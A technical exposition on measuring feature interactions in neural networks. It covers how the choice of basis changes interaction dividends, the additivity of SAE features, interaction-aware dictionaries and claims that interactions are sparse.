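In a coalition $S$, the analyst keeps the contributions of the players in $S$, removes the others and runs the rest of the network from the changed activation. If $g$ is the function that the rest of the network computes, up to and including the readout, then

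$$v(S) = g\Bigl(h_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i\Bigr).$$

With neurons as players, $\delta_i$ has the value of neuron $i$ in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $h_0$ is usually zero. With dictionary features, $\delta_i = z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $z_i$ is its strength on this token. The fixed part $h_0$ then contains everything the chosen features leave out, much like the unmasked background words in a text experiment.

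Changing the basis usually keeps only the values of the empty and full coalitions, because every other coalition now stands for a different activation vector. No formula can therefore turn the old dividends into the new ones, and the analyst has to run the network again. In the earlier sections, by contrast, recoding keeps the value of every coalition, merging keeps the values of some, and splitting keeps all the old values and adds new ones.

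Changing the players can remove an interaction entirely, as the product of two neurons shows. Let $g(h) = h_1h_2$, with $h = (1,1)$ and a fixed part of zero. If the two neurons are the players, their contributions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each alone gives a product of 0 and both together give 1, so this is a pure AND game. Suppose the players are instead the diagonal direction and the direction perpendicular to it. The vector $(1,1)$ lies entirely along the diagonal, so the diagonal player contributes $(1,1)$ and the other contributes nothing. The diagonal player produces the whole effect, and there is no interaction.

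Between these two cases, the interaction changes smoothly. If the analyst rotates the axes by an angle $\theta$, the dividend of the pair is $\cos^2 2\theta$:

| Rotation | First player alone | Second player alone | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (neurons) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15° | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.75 |
| 30° | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| 45° (diagonal) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a single activation $h$, an analyst can always remove the interactions by choosing a basis whose first direction points from $h_0$ to $h$. One player then contributes all of $h - h_0$, and the others contribute nothing. This works for any network, so a lack of interaction on one input is no evidence about the network if the analyst was free to choose the basis for that input.

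The diagonal basis does better than that in the product example, because it works for every activation:

$$h_1h_2 = \tfrac14(h_1+h_2)^2 - \tfrac14(h_1-h_2)^2.$$

The first term depends only on the diagonal player and the second only on the perpendicular one. At $h = (3,1)$, the diagonal player contributes $(2,2)$ and the perpendicular player contributes $(1,-1)$. The output is 4 with the diagonal player alone, −1 with the perpendicular player alone and 3 with both, so the pair's dividend is 0, whereas it is 3 when the players are neurons.

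### What the rest of the network has to do with it

If the rest of the network is affine over the tested activations, no basis shows an interaction. An affine function has the form $g(h) = c + w \cdot h$, so

$$v(S) = c + w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w \cdot \delta_i.$$

If the readout is a linear function of the chosen layer's activations, with weights $w$, then a player that changes those activations by $\delta_i$ adds $w \cdot \delta_i$ to the value of every coalition it joins, whichever directions the analyst chose. An interaction between directions therefore always comes from a nonlinear step between the chosen layer and the readout.

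The reverse doesn't hold, because a nonlinear function can also be free of interactions in many bases. For example, the squared length $h_1^2 + h_2^2$ has no interactions between perpendicular players, because the squared lengths of perpendicular contributions add up by Pythagoras' theorem. Dictionary features usually aren't perpendicular, so two of them usually interact, with a dividend of $2\,\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2$.

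Both examples are quadratic functions. For any quadratic $g$, the dividend of a pair is

$$a(\{i,j\}) = \delta_i^{\top} H\, \delta_j,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$, which describes its curvature. Larger sets have no dividends. The eigenvectors of $H$ give a perpendicular basis in which every pair's dividend is zero, and for $h_1h_2$ these are the diagonal and its perpendicular. If the directions don't have to be perpendicular, the solution isn't unique. The directions $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ also turn $h_1h_2$ into a sum of two separate effects, as do infinitely many other pairs.

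Networks aren't quadratic, and their nonlinear steps can favour a particular basis. Suppose the next step applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to each of two neurons and adds the results: $g(h) = \max(h_1,0) + \max(h_2,0)$. The two neurons never interact, but the diagonal direction and its perpendicular interact on some activations. At $h = (2,-1)$, their components give 1 and 1.5 separately but 2 together, a dividend of −0.5. For some other functions, such as the product of three neurons, every basis of three directions has interactions on some activations.

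### Measuring departures from additivity

Researchers often find out what individual SAE features do and then combine several of them in an explanation or an intervention. This works best if the features' effects are additive. The SAE's decoder adds features to rebuild the activation, but the later layers need not respond additively. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested how close the effects are to additive.

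Their measure is the SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR. Each contribution is kept or removed by a fair coin, so all coalitions are equally likely. The best first-order approximation of the score is a constant plus one number for each feature. SAR$_1$ is the share of the score's variance across coalitions that this approximation leaves unexplained. SAR$_2$ is the share left unexplained when the approximation also includes a number for every pair.

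Ma and colleagues prove that the residual consists entirely of interactions above the chosen order. In terms of the Banzhaf interaction index $I_{\mathrm{B}}$, their result for a fair coin is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\sum_{|B|>r} 4^{-|B|}\, I_{\mathrm{B}}(B)^2}{\sum_{|B|\ge 1} 4^{-|B|}\, I_{\mathrm{B}}(B)^2}.$$

The formula holds because the Fourier basis functions are uncorrelated when each player is included or left out by an independent coin toss. The variance is then the sum of the squared coefficients, and each coefficient is a rescaled Banzhaf score.

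In the product example with neurons as players, the Banzhaf scores are 1/2 for each neuron and 1 for the pair. Each of the three terms is $\tfrac1{16}$, so SAR$_1$ is 1/3. SAR$_1$ falls to 0.18 at a rotation of 15°, 0.02 at 30° and 0 at 45°.

In the pure AND game, SAR$_1$ is well below 1 even though neither player has any effect alone. It can also be close to zero when an important interaction affects few coalitions. In the game $z_1 + z_1z_2\cdots z_{10}$, the interaction among all ten players contributes half of the full score, but SAR$_1$ is only 0.004. A residual of 2% therefore means that adding individual effects predicts random coalitions well, not that interactions make up 2% of the effect on the original activation.

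A second theorem by Ma and colleagues bounds how often an approximation ranks two coalitions in the wrong order. They weight each mistake by the squared difference between the coalitions' true scores, and prove that for the best approximation of order $r$, the weighted share of mistakes is at most SAR$_r$. If an approximation reverses two coalitions, its error in predicting the difference between their scores must be at least as large as the true difference. Frequent reversals between coalitions with very different scores would therefore require a large residual.

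### What the experiments found

The main experiments used three language models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, each with an existing SAE. Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in each model, which makes 18 settings:

- copying a repeated name
- making a verb agree with its subject
- choosing a gendered pronoun
- recalling a fact
- identifying the indirect object of a sentence
- comparing two numbers

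The score was usually the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. For each prompt, the players were the 16 features with the largest activations at one layer and token. Sixteen players can form 65,536 coalitions. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of these, fitted each approximation to 256 and tested it on the other 128.

With 1,000 prompts per setting, the median SAR$_1$ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 at the main layers, so individual effects explained more than 90% of the variance on a typical prompt. The median was positive in all 57 settings, which included other layers and four smaller models. A positive median means little by itself, because a squared error can't be negative and any curvature makes it positive. In a control where the score was a linear function of the activation, however, the largest median was about $10^{-13}$, so the method itself doesn't create residuals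 of the size found in the models.

The residual depended strongly on the layer. It fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons, probably because fewer nonlinear steps remain after a late layer. For name copying in Mistral, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24, but in Llama it rose from 0.200 at the earliest layer to 0.256 at the latest. A reported interaction between features is therefore specific to a layer as well as to a prompt.

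The residual also depended on how much of each contribution the analyst removed. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each absent feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. This is expected for a smooth function, because halving small changes halves their individual effects but divides the interaction of each pair by about four.

### Dictionary features against random rotations

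To find out whether the learned features matter, Ma and colleagues compared them with random mixtures of the same 16 contributions. The mixtures span the same directions and have the same total, so the empty and full coalitions are unchanged. With three features, one such set of mixtures is

$$\tfrac23\delta_1 + \tfrac23\delta_2 - \tfrac13\delta_3, \qquad -\tfrac13\delta_1 + \tfrac23\delta_2 + \tfrac23\delta_3, \qquad \tfrac23\delta_1 - \tfrac13\delta_2 + \tfrac23\delta_3.$$

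The weights form a rotation matrix, and the three mixtures add up to $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3$. Here the analyst mixes existing contributions, which differs slightly from the product example, where the analyst rotated the axes and divided the activation among the new directions.

Using 100 prompts per setting and eight rotations per prompt, Ma and colleagues found a lower median residual for the SAE features in all 18 settings. The size of the advantage varied widely, as six of the settings show:

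| Model and behaviour | SAE features | Random rotations | Prompts on which the SAE was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Mistral, pronouns | 0.0243 | 0.1411 | 98% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, name copying | 0.0410 | 0.0833 | 98% |
| Gemma, indirect object | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

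The last two settings are close to ties. In the other 16, the SAE had the lower residual on at least 87% of prompts. The 100 prompts weren't always typical of the full 1,000. For example, the median residual of Gemma's indirect-object features was 0.021 on the 100 prompts and 0.042 on the full 1,000. The comparison is still fair for the 100 prompts, since both kinds of players were tested on them.

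Larger changes to the activation don't explain the advantage, because averaged over all coalitions, the random mixtures produce activations with the same mean and spread in every direction as the SAE features do. But the mixtures' individual activations are less natural. For example, keeping only the first mixture above sets the third feature's strength to minus one third of its original value. The usual SAEs never produce negative strengths, so later layers may respond unusually to such an activation.

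Another way to understand the result is that random mixing turns the curvature of a single feature into interactions between players. Suppose the later layers respond to three features separately, but their response to the first feature is curved, with $\delta_1^{\top} H \delta_1 = m$. The features do not interact, because each is either fully present or absent and the curvature only changes the first feature's individual effect. When the three mixtures are the players, the same curvature produces pair dividends of $-\tfrac29m$, $\tfrac49m$ and $-\tfrac29m$.

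The lower residuals therefore suggest that more of the network's curvature lies within individual SAE features than within random mixtures of them. Nothing in the comparison guarantees this result, so it reflects a real property of the features. That is still a weaker claim than saying the network uses SAE features as its basic units. Neurons, principal components and features from other kinds of dictionaries would be stronger baselines than random mixtures, but Ma and colleagues didn't test them in this comparison.

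The choice of players also limits which interactions the residual includes. Features that aren't players stay fixed in the background, so interactions that need one of them to change are left out. Adding players can capture more of these interactions. In Gemma-3 1B, the residual for comparing numbers rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20.

### How much pairs add

First-order models ranked the held-out coalitions well. Rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, averaged 0.9782 over the 18 settings. Adding all 120 pairs raised the average to 0.9959 and improved rank fidelity in every setting. The gain matters more when someone uses the model to pick the best coalition, because the average loss from picking a worse one fell from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range of scores.

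A pairwise model has 137 coefficients, against 17 for a first-order model, so some improvement could come from its flexibility. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples. The models with pairs did better in all 18 settings. This rules out the number of coefficients as the explanation, but it isn't a fair comparison of pairs and triples, because the pairwise models included every pair, while the models with triples included only about a fifth of the 560 possible triples.

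SAR$_2$ gives more direct evidence of what pairs leave out. Pairs accounted for 87% of the first-order residual for verb agreement in Mistral, but only 28% for comparing numbers in Gemma. Both figures are probably too low. A model with 137 coefficients fitted to 256 observations makes sizeable errors on new data, and the usual formula for least squares suggests that these errors roughly double the measured SAR$_2$. The same formula predicts that increasing the number of observations from 192 to 256 lowers the residual by about 40%, which matches the figures in the paper. Ma and colleagues warn against reading the fitted SAR$_2$ as a precise estimate.

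They also compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. An SAE's reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to how well first-order models predicted the effect of its features. SAR$_1$ was a better guide, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the rate at which those models got the direction of a change wrong. Some correlation was expected, because both numbers measure the errors of the same fitted models. The weak relation with reconstruction is more informative, since it means that the features of an accurate dictionary need not combine additively.

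### Adding features instead of removing them

Ma and colleagues also studied steering, in which a researcher adds directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took 16 features that earlier work had selected to improve Llama's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A coalition was a set of features to add, and its value was the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions. They tested 1,024 coalitions and used half for fitting.

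The effects were much less additive than in the other experiments. SAR$_1$ was 0.642, and the first-order model reached a rank fidelity of only 0.5874. Adding pairs raised rank fidelity to 0.7790 and reduced the residual to 0.389. (The paper's abstract also mentions gains on five benchmarks, but its body reports only this one.) The individual effects of steering directions are therefore likely to predict their combined effect poorly.

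The larger residual may not come only from adding features instead of removing them, because the layers and the readout also changed. The 16 steering features are in 16 different layers, from layer 12 to layer 30, so a direction added early passes through many nonlinear steps before it meets the later ones. The readout is accuracy, which counts each answer as right or wrong, so two directions can correct an answer together when neither does alone, even if their effects on the logits are additive.

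The gain from pairs also varied by subject. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry but fell in four of the 14 subjects, with the largest drop in law, from 0.51 to 0.42. In law, maths and economics, the residual on new coalitions also rose. The best pairwise approximation can't have a larger squared error than the best first-order one, so these rises point to errors in fitting the additional coefficients. In engineering, the residual improved from 0.224 to 0.187 while rank fidelity fell by 0.004. This can happen because a least-squares fit minimises squared error, which doesn't guarantee the best ranking.

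### Assuming additivity

MinShap assumes near-additivity. It relies on null monotonicity, the condition that a feature with no effect in one context also has no effect in any larger context. Zheng and Raskutti expect SAE features to nearly satisfy this condition because of how SAEs are trained, but acknowledge that remaining interactions could violate it.

Their formal argument requires a feature to have an effect in any context where restoring it changes the activation. Restoring an active SAE feature always changes the activation, so every active feature would need to have an effect in every context. The two neurons in the product example violate this condition, because restoring either one alone changes the activation but leaves the product at 0. SAE training encourages additivity in the decoder, but the condition depends on the layers after it.

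Ma and colleagues found small residuals at late layers, which gives the assumption some support, but only on average over coalitions. MinShap depends on the single context in which a feature contributes least, and the residual could be large there even if the average is low. Zheng and Raskutti also mask differently, rebuilding the activation from the kept features alone, so the score of their full coalition is that of the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation.

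### Interactions inside the decoder

Other researchers have built interactions into the dictionary itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, start from the word "Starbucks". A standard SAE can give the company its own feature, or it can activate a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, but the sum of those two directions looks the same when a text merely mentions stars and coffee. PolySAE adds terms to the decoder for pairs and triples of active features:

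$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}.$$

The vectors $b_{ij}$ and $c_{ijk}$ let a combination of features point in a new direction. A dictionary with 16,384 features has far too many combinations to store a separate vector for each, so PolySAE builds them from a small number of shared directions. For GPT-2 Small, this adds about 3% to the SAE's parameters.

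These interactions describe how features combine to produce an activation, before later layers process it, so they differ from those SAR measures. If an analyst switches PolySAE features on and off, a pair can have a dividend even when the rest of the network is affine, because removing "star" also removes the vector for "star" with "coffee". With a separate "Starbucks" feature, the same part of the activation belongs to one player. The choice of decoder can therefore change an effect of order 1 into one of order 2.

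Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with standard SAEs on four language models and found that reconstruction was about equally accurate. Classifiers that used one feature to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story, scored about 8 points higher on average with PolySAE on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. The gain was about 12 points on GPT-2 Small and 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model tested. The strength of a pair's interaction had almost no correlation with how often the two features fired together ($r = 0.06$), so the pair terms don't just record common combinations.

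Whether the pairs are meaningful is less certain. A language model rated how well 70,000 of the stronger pairs matched the concept that their two features suggest, and it scored 12% of them above 0.9. That rate is hard to judge without the rate for randomly paired features. Koromilas and colleagues also report that "interaction directions" steer GPT-2 toward the combined concept. For example, adding the "canada" and "oil" directions led the model to name the Keystone pipeline. Steering improved the rank of the intended word in 230 of 324 cases, compared with no steering.

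The steering vector in that test was the sum of the two features' ordinary directions, without the pair term. The result therefore shows that training with pair terms changed the individual directions in a useful way, but it doesn't test the vectors $b_{ij}$. An experiment could test those by adding them separately. Better features also don't show that the network multiplies "star" by "coffee" when it processes the word, because researchers fit the encoder and decoder to the activations afterwards.

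### Coordinates chosen to interact less

An analyst can also choose the directions to reduce interactions. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proposes this because many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so some apparent connections between neurons depend only on which setting training reached. A description that doesn't depend on the setting should leave those connections out.

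They prove a version of this for simple ReLU networks. A network can lose effective parameters because the activations in a layer do not use all the available dimensions, or because several ReLU units switch on and off for exactly the same inputs and so act together like a linear step. For every effective parameter lost in either way, there is a description of the network in which at least one additional pair of directions in neighbouring layers is unconnected.

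"Interaction" here means a connection from a direction in one layer to a direction in the next, not a joint effect of two players. In a linear layer, every direction can influence every direction in the next layer, but the dividend of any group of two or more is zero. Having few connections does limit the order of joint effects, because a direction that depends on only three others can't reflect a joint effect of more than three. Across several layers the limit grows quickly, since each of those three can depend on three more.

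Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the Interaction Basis, which removes directions that don't vary or don't affect the output. If the step between two layers is linear, the basis connects each direction to at most one direction in the next layer. They conjectured that it would make real networks easier to interpret.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that works on one layer at a time. It rescales the principal components of the activations to equal variance, computes how sensitive the next layer is to each direction on every data point, and then rotates the axes to align with the main patterns of sensitivity. To measure sparsity, the researchers removed connections, weakest first, until the network's performance fell by a set amount.

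The basis worked best on small image classifiers. It needed fewer connections than principal components did in every layer of all five networks, and about 25 connections between neighbouring layers were enough in the network described in detail. One direction separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the full classifier. Setting it to the average value for the correct group raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

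The results were weaker elsewhere. In small transformers that perform modular addition, the basis always needed fewer connections in the attention layer, but in the following layer it did so in only three of five networks. In GPT-2 Small, both the new basis and principal components allowed 80% to 95% of connections to be removed under a loose limit on performance loss. The new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage, and its directions were no easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form isn't applicable to large language models.

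One reason may be that the method allows no more directions than the layer has neurons. SAEs drop this restriction because a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, with only a few active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found SAE features easier to interpret than the features in their own basis.

### Finding units or building in the result

If an analyst chooses a basis because it has few interactions, the low count is no longer evidence about the network. The same problem arises when an optimiser splits interactions into ANDs and ORs by picking the shortest list. The extreme case is a single activation, where choosing a direction along it removes every interaction. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly note that connections are always sparsest in a basis fitted to a single data point.

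It is harder to find one basis that avoids interaction on many inputs. With the function $\max(h_1,0) + \max(h_2,0)$, only the two neurons avoid interaction on every activation, so a search for low interaction would find the units that the next step uses. With the product $h_1h_2$, the same search could return the diagonal basis, which describes multiplication as a difference between two squares. That description would suit a network that computes products by squaring sums, but it would be misleading for one that multiplies directly, as some gated layers do. The interaction scores alone can't distinguish the two networks, because both compute the same function.

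Evidence for a chosen basis therefore has to come from something other than the criterion that selected it. For example, the method chose the animal and vehicle direction for its effect on the next layer, without using the labels, and the correction experiment then showed that the direction controlled a recognisable part of the classifier's task.

A standard SAE learns to reconstruct activations from few features, and its training doesn't use the effects of feature combinations on later layers. The low residuals for SAE features in Ma and colleagues are therefore not a direct product of the training objective, which makes them stronger evidence than sparsity would be. But the objective could still favour low residuals indirectly, because it rewards a dictionary for combining features that often fire together, and a combined feature hides any interaction between its parts. Comparisons with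 random rotations can't reveal this, because the rotations start from the combined features.

An analyst could also search for the mixture of the 16 contributions with the lowest residual on one set of prompts, then compare it with the SAE features on new prompts. If the SAE features did nearly as well, they would be unusual among the available bases, not just better than random ones. Another test would be to split known combined features into their parts and measure the residual again. A sharp rise would mean that the dictionary had made the network look more additive by merging players.

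## What findings of sparse interaction show

Quanshi Zhang's group claims that a trained network uses only a few dozen interactions on each input, although ten players can form more than a thousand. It supports this with a theorem about when interactions are sparse and with counts from image classifiers and language models. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared under a slightly different title, contains the theorem and the ten-word experiments described earlier.

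### The sparsity theorem

Let $u(S) = v(S) - v(\emptyset)$, and let $\bar u_m$ be the average of $u$ over all coalitions of $m$ players. The theorem has three conditions:

- No set of more than $M$ players has a nonzero dividend, for some $M$ below $n$.
- The average $\bar u_m$ never falls as $m$ grows.
- For some constant $p$, $\bar u_{m'} \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar u_m$ whenever $m' \le m$, so the average does not collapse when players are removed.

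Ren and colleagues consider these conditions common. An AND of 100 image regions would vanish if any one region were hidden, so they regard such an interaction as overfitting. They also expect a well-trained classifier's confidence to rise as more of an object is shown, and expect the classifier to recognise a partly hidden object.

The proof works with totals for each order. Let $A_k$ be the sum of all dividends of order $k$. A given set of $k$ players lies inside a random coalition of $m$ players with probability $q_{m,k} = \frac{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}$, so

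$$\bar u_m = q_{m,1}\,A_1 + q_{m,2}\,A_2 + \dots + q_{m,m}\,A_m.$$

Limits on the averages therefore limit the sums $A_k$. To get from a sum to a count, Ren and colleagues use a threshold $\tau$, above which a dividend counts as salient, and a cancellation ratio $\eta_k$. The ratio is $|A_k|$ divided by the total absolute strength of the order-$k$ dividends. It is 1 if they all have the same sign and close to 0 if positive and negative ones nearly cancel. The number of salient interactions of order $k$ then satisfies

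$$R_k \le \frac{|A_k|}{\tau\,\eta_k}.$$

The right-hand side is the total absolute strength divided by the threshold. This inequality holds for any list of numbers, since, for example, 20 numbers with absolute values of at least 1 have a total absolute value of at least 20. The three conditions matter only if they keep $A_k$ small. Ren and colleagues write $A_k$ as $\bar u_1$ times an expression whose leading term grows like $n^{p+\delta}$. They measured $p$ at about 0.9 to 1.5 on three language models, so growth would be slow if $\delta$ were small.

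### A dense game that meets the conditions

The conditions do not guarantee that $\delta$ is small. For example, with ten players, the score could be the OR of the first nine, so that the tenth has no effect. The highest interaction order is then 9, which satisfies the first condition with $M = 9$, the value Ren and colleagues used in their experiments with ten players. The average score is 0.9 for one player and 1 for any larger number, so it never falls, and the second condition holds. The third holds with $p$ as low as 0.16. But all 511 nonempty sets of the first nine players have dividends of $+1$ or $-1$, so almost half of the 1,024 possible sets are salient.

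This happens because $\delta$ is large. The dividends of order 4 sum to −126, which is 140 times $\bar u_1$ in size, and $10^{p+\delta}$ reaches 140 only if $\delta$ is about 2. With more players, the same construction keeps half of all sets salient, so no fixed exponent is enough. Cancellation doesn't explain the result, because the dividends of each order all have the same sign and $\eta_k = 1$.

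Ren and colleagues list ORs of many players as an exception and say that these ORs violate the order cap. They do violate a low cap, but with ten players a cap of 9 excludes only the set of all ten. A low cap gives sparsity even without the other two conditions. For example, if no interaction has more than three players, ten players can have at most 175 interactions, counting individual effects.

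Conversely, the sparsest possible game with an interaction fails the third condition. In the rain sentence with words as players, the only nonzero dividend is that of the idiom's four words together. No word has an effect on its own, so $\bar u_1 = 0$. The full sentence scores 2, so no value of $p$ satisfies the condition.

Real networks also had few salient interactions when the second condition failed. Ren and colleagues tested 1,000 passages from the SQuAD dataset and found that the average output rose steadily, as that condition requires, on 85% to 90% of them, depending on the model. These passages had 29 to 51 salient interactions on average. The others had 43 to 80, still a small part of the 1,024 possible, so something other than the second condition must explain their low counts.

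### The conditions after merging or splitting

A cap on interaction order still holds after players are merged, because merging can't raise the highest order, but the cap may no longer exclude anything. With ten players, a cap of 5 excludes 386 of the 1,024 possible sets. After the players are merged into five pairs, it excludes none of the 32 sets that remain. Splitting a player can produce interactions above the cap, because the effect of one player can become an AND or an OR of all its pieces.

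The second condition can fail when players are merged. Suppose that three words score 0.5 each alone, the first two score 3 together, the other two pairs score 0.5 each, and all three words together score 1.5. The average scores for sets of zero to three words are 0, 0.5, 1.33 and 1.5, so they rise at every step, and the third condition holds with $p$ around 1.4. If the first two words become one player, the averages are 0, 1.75 and 1.5. The average now falls at the last step, although the model and its scores have not changed.

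Splitting a player can also break the second condition, because it adds coalitions that the old scores don't constrain. Suppose a score for unhappiness is 0 for the empty coalition, 1 for "unhappy", 0 for "un" and −3 for "happy". If "unhappy" is one player, the average score over coalitions of each size rises from 0 to 1, but if "un" and "happy" are separate players, it falls from 0 to −1.5 before rising to 1.

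The third condition fails for the rain sentence when words are the players, but holds with $p = 1$ when the idiom is one player. Merging players can also make the condition fail. If a score adds the exclusive-or of players 1 and 2 to the AND of players 1, 2 and 3, its averages are 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 1, which satisfy the condition with $p = 1$. After players 1 and 2 are merged, the two remaining players each score 0 alone and 1 together, so the condition fails for every $p$.

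Ren and colleagues write that their proof is "agnostic to the selection of input variables". The proof applies to any players that meet its conditions, but an analyst who changes the players has to check the conditions again. In a test on a handwritten-digit classifier, Ren and colleagues enlarged the image regions that served as players from 3×3 pixels to 5×5 and 7×7. The interactions remained sparse, so the result doesn't depend on one patch size. Regrouping a fixed set of regions would test the choice of players more directly.

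Such a test could compare the interactions under all 945 ways of grouping the ten players into five pairs. It would not require running the network again, because every coalition of the merged players is already among the 1,024 that the researchers measured.

### A version without an order cap

In their 2026 paper on symbolic patterns, Zhang and colleagues replaced the three conditions with two. The average output must rise with the number of players present, and the gain from each added player must differ from the previous gain by at most $C/n$. The new conditions do not cap the order of interactions, and the list may contain both AND and OR interactions. This covers the OR of nine players, which needs only one OR term.

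Their bound on the number of salient interactions is

$$U = \frac{L}{\eta\,\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the threshold, and $\eta$ again measures cancellation within each order. The number $L$ (written $M$ in the paper) is computed from the averages alone. It is the smallest total size that the order sums, for ANDs and ORs together, can have while reproducing every average to within $\varepsilon$.

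The two conditions don't imply sparsity by themselves, because interactions that cancel don't change the averages. In any ten-player game, an analyst could add $+1$ to the dividends of 60 triples and $-1$ to those of the other 60 without changing any average or $L$. The new game would therefore meet both conditions exactly when the original did. Only $\eta$ would reveal the extra interactions, and calculating $\eta$ requires extracting the interactions first.

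Zhang and colleagues measured $\eta$. For language models it averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 on about 97% of inputs. For image classifiers it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 on about 87%. If the score rises by 1 from the empty to the full coalition and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, $L$ is at least 0.98. At the average $\eta$, the bound is then at least 130 for a language model and at least 198 for an image classifier. The networks had far fewer salient interactions than these bounds allow, so the theory is consistent with the low counts but doesn't explain them.

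### How the studies counted

In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) counted interactions in classifiers for images, tabular data and three-dimensional objects. The table compares their design with three others from the same group. "Full effect" means the size of $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, averaged over inputs.

| Study and models | Players | Who chose them | Replacement for an absent player | Readout | Threshold | Result |
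|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues (2023), language models | 10 words | annotators in an earlier study | baseline value | log-odds of the next word | 5% of the strongest interaction | 29 to 51 on average, of 1,024 |
| Li and Zhang, images and 3D objects | 8 to 10 parts | annotators | average value, black, or the object's centre | log-odds of the true class | 5% of the strongest interaction | about 20 to 80 |
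| Ren and colleagues (2024), image classifiers | 10 patches | random choice | baseline value | log-odds of the true class | 3% of the full effect | medium orders before training, then low, then rising |
| Zhang and colleagues, image classifiers | 10 of 25 blocks | highest average activation | baseline vector | log-odds of the true class | 2% of the full effect | 10 to 79 on average across all models, of 2,048 |
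| Zhang and colleagues, language models | 10 words or phrases | the researchers | baseline embedding | log-odds of the next token | 2% of the full effect | included in the range above |

The counts include the effects of single players, which the group calls first-order interactions, so with ten players, up to ten of the "interactions" may be individual effects. The 2023 counts for language models cover only AND interactions. Before counting, an optimiser could also change each score by up to 4% of the difference between the scores of the full and empty coalitions to shorten the list.

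In the 2026 experiments on language models, a player could be a whole phrase. This makes sense if the aim is a readable explanation, but it hides interactions between words in the same phrase, which are the words most likely to interact.

Zhang and colleagues found similar counts in language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and concluded that sparsity is "an intrinsic organizing principle" of what networks learn. But they also used about the same number of players for every model. Varying the number of players would show whether the count depends on the network or on the experimental design. It would also test the theory more directly, because the theory concerns how the count grows with $n$.

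### What a count of about 50 means

Ten players form 45 pairs, which makes 55 sets when the individual players are included. If every word in a text interacted with every other word and no larger set had an effect, the network would look sparse, because only about 5% of all 1,024 sets would count. The average counts for language models are a little lower than 55. They are good evidence that most large sets have weak interactions, but they are little help in judging whether interactions between pairs are sparse.

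If the 1,024 scores were independent random numbers, roughly two thirds of the dividends would exceed 5% of the strongest one. The low counts therefore show that the networks' scores have more structure than random numbers.

The number of salient terms also depends on the threshold. Suppose each of ten players multiplies the score by 1.2, so that $v(S) = 1.2^{|S|}$. Every set of $s$ players then has a nonzero dividend of $0.2^s$, which is 0.2 for one player, 0.04 for a pair and 0.008 for a triple. The 5% threshold, measured against the strongest dividend, is 0.01, so 55 terms count as salient (the ten players and the 45 pairs). A 2% threshold measured against the full effect of 5.19 is 0.10, so only the ten individual effects count.

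Ren and colleagues defend their threshold by arguing that most interactions below it are exactly zero, since it would be a strange coincidence for hundreds of scores to nearly cancel without cancelling exactly. In the multiplication game, however, 968 dividends are small but nonzero, and this requires no coincidence because smooth curves routinely produce such dividends. Together, the triples and larger sets account for 27% of the rise from the empty to the full coalition.

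Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a short list of terms predicts the scores. The 100 strongest AND and OR terms, plus a constant, explained 99.7% of the variance over all masked versions of the inputs. This is a strong result, because even the 100 largest Fourier terms would explain less than half the variance of random scores. But most coalitions contain about half the players, so a list can fit well on average and still be wrong about the complete input. In the multiplication game, the 55 individual and pair terms, plus a constant, explain 95% of the variance but miss about a quarter of the rise at the full coalition. Reporting the error on the complete input separately would reveal such cases. Fitting the same 55 terms to the real networks would show how much the larger interactions add.

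### Recurrence across inputs and networks

Li and Zhang accept that the dividend formula could be "just a mathematical transformation", so they looked for evidence beyond sparsity. In one test, they checked whether the same interactions recur across inputs. For each dataset, they collected the interactions that were most often salient in one class. Between 30 and 100 of these usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in an individual input.

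Zhang and colleagues obtained similar results with nine annotated parts. The 100 most common interactions covered 83.0% of the salient ones in 50 photographs of faces with glasses, and 68.7% in 100 of motorbikes. Choosing 100 at random from the 1,024 possible AND and OR terms would cover about 10%. The common interactions were apparently identified from the same images used to test them, so coverage on new images may be lower.

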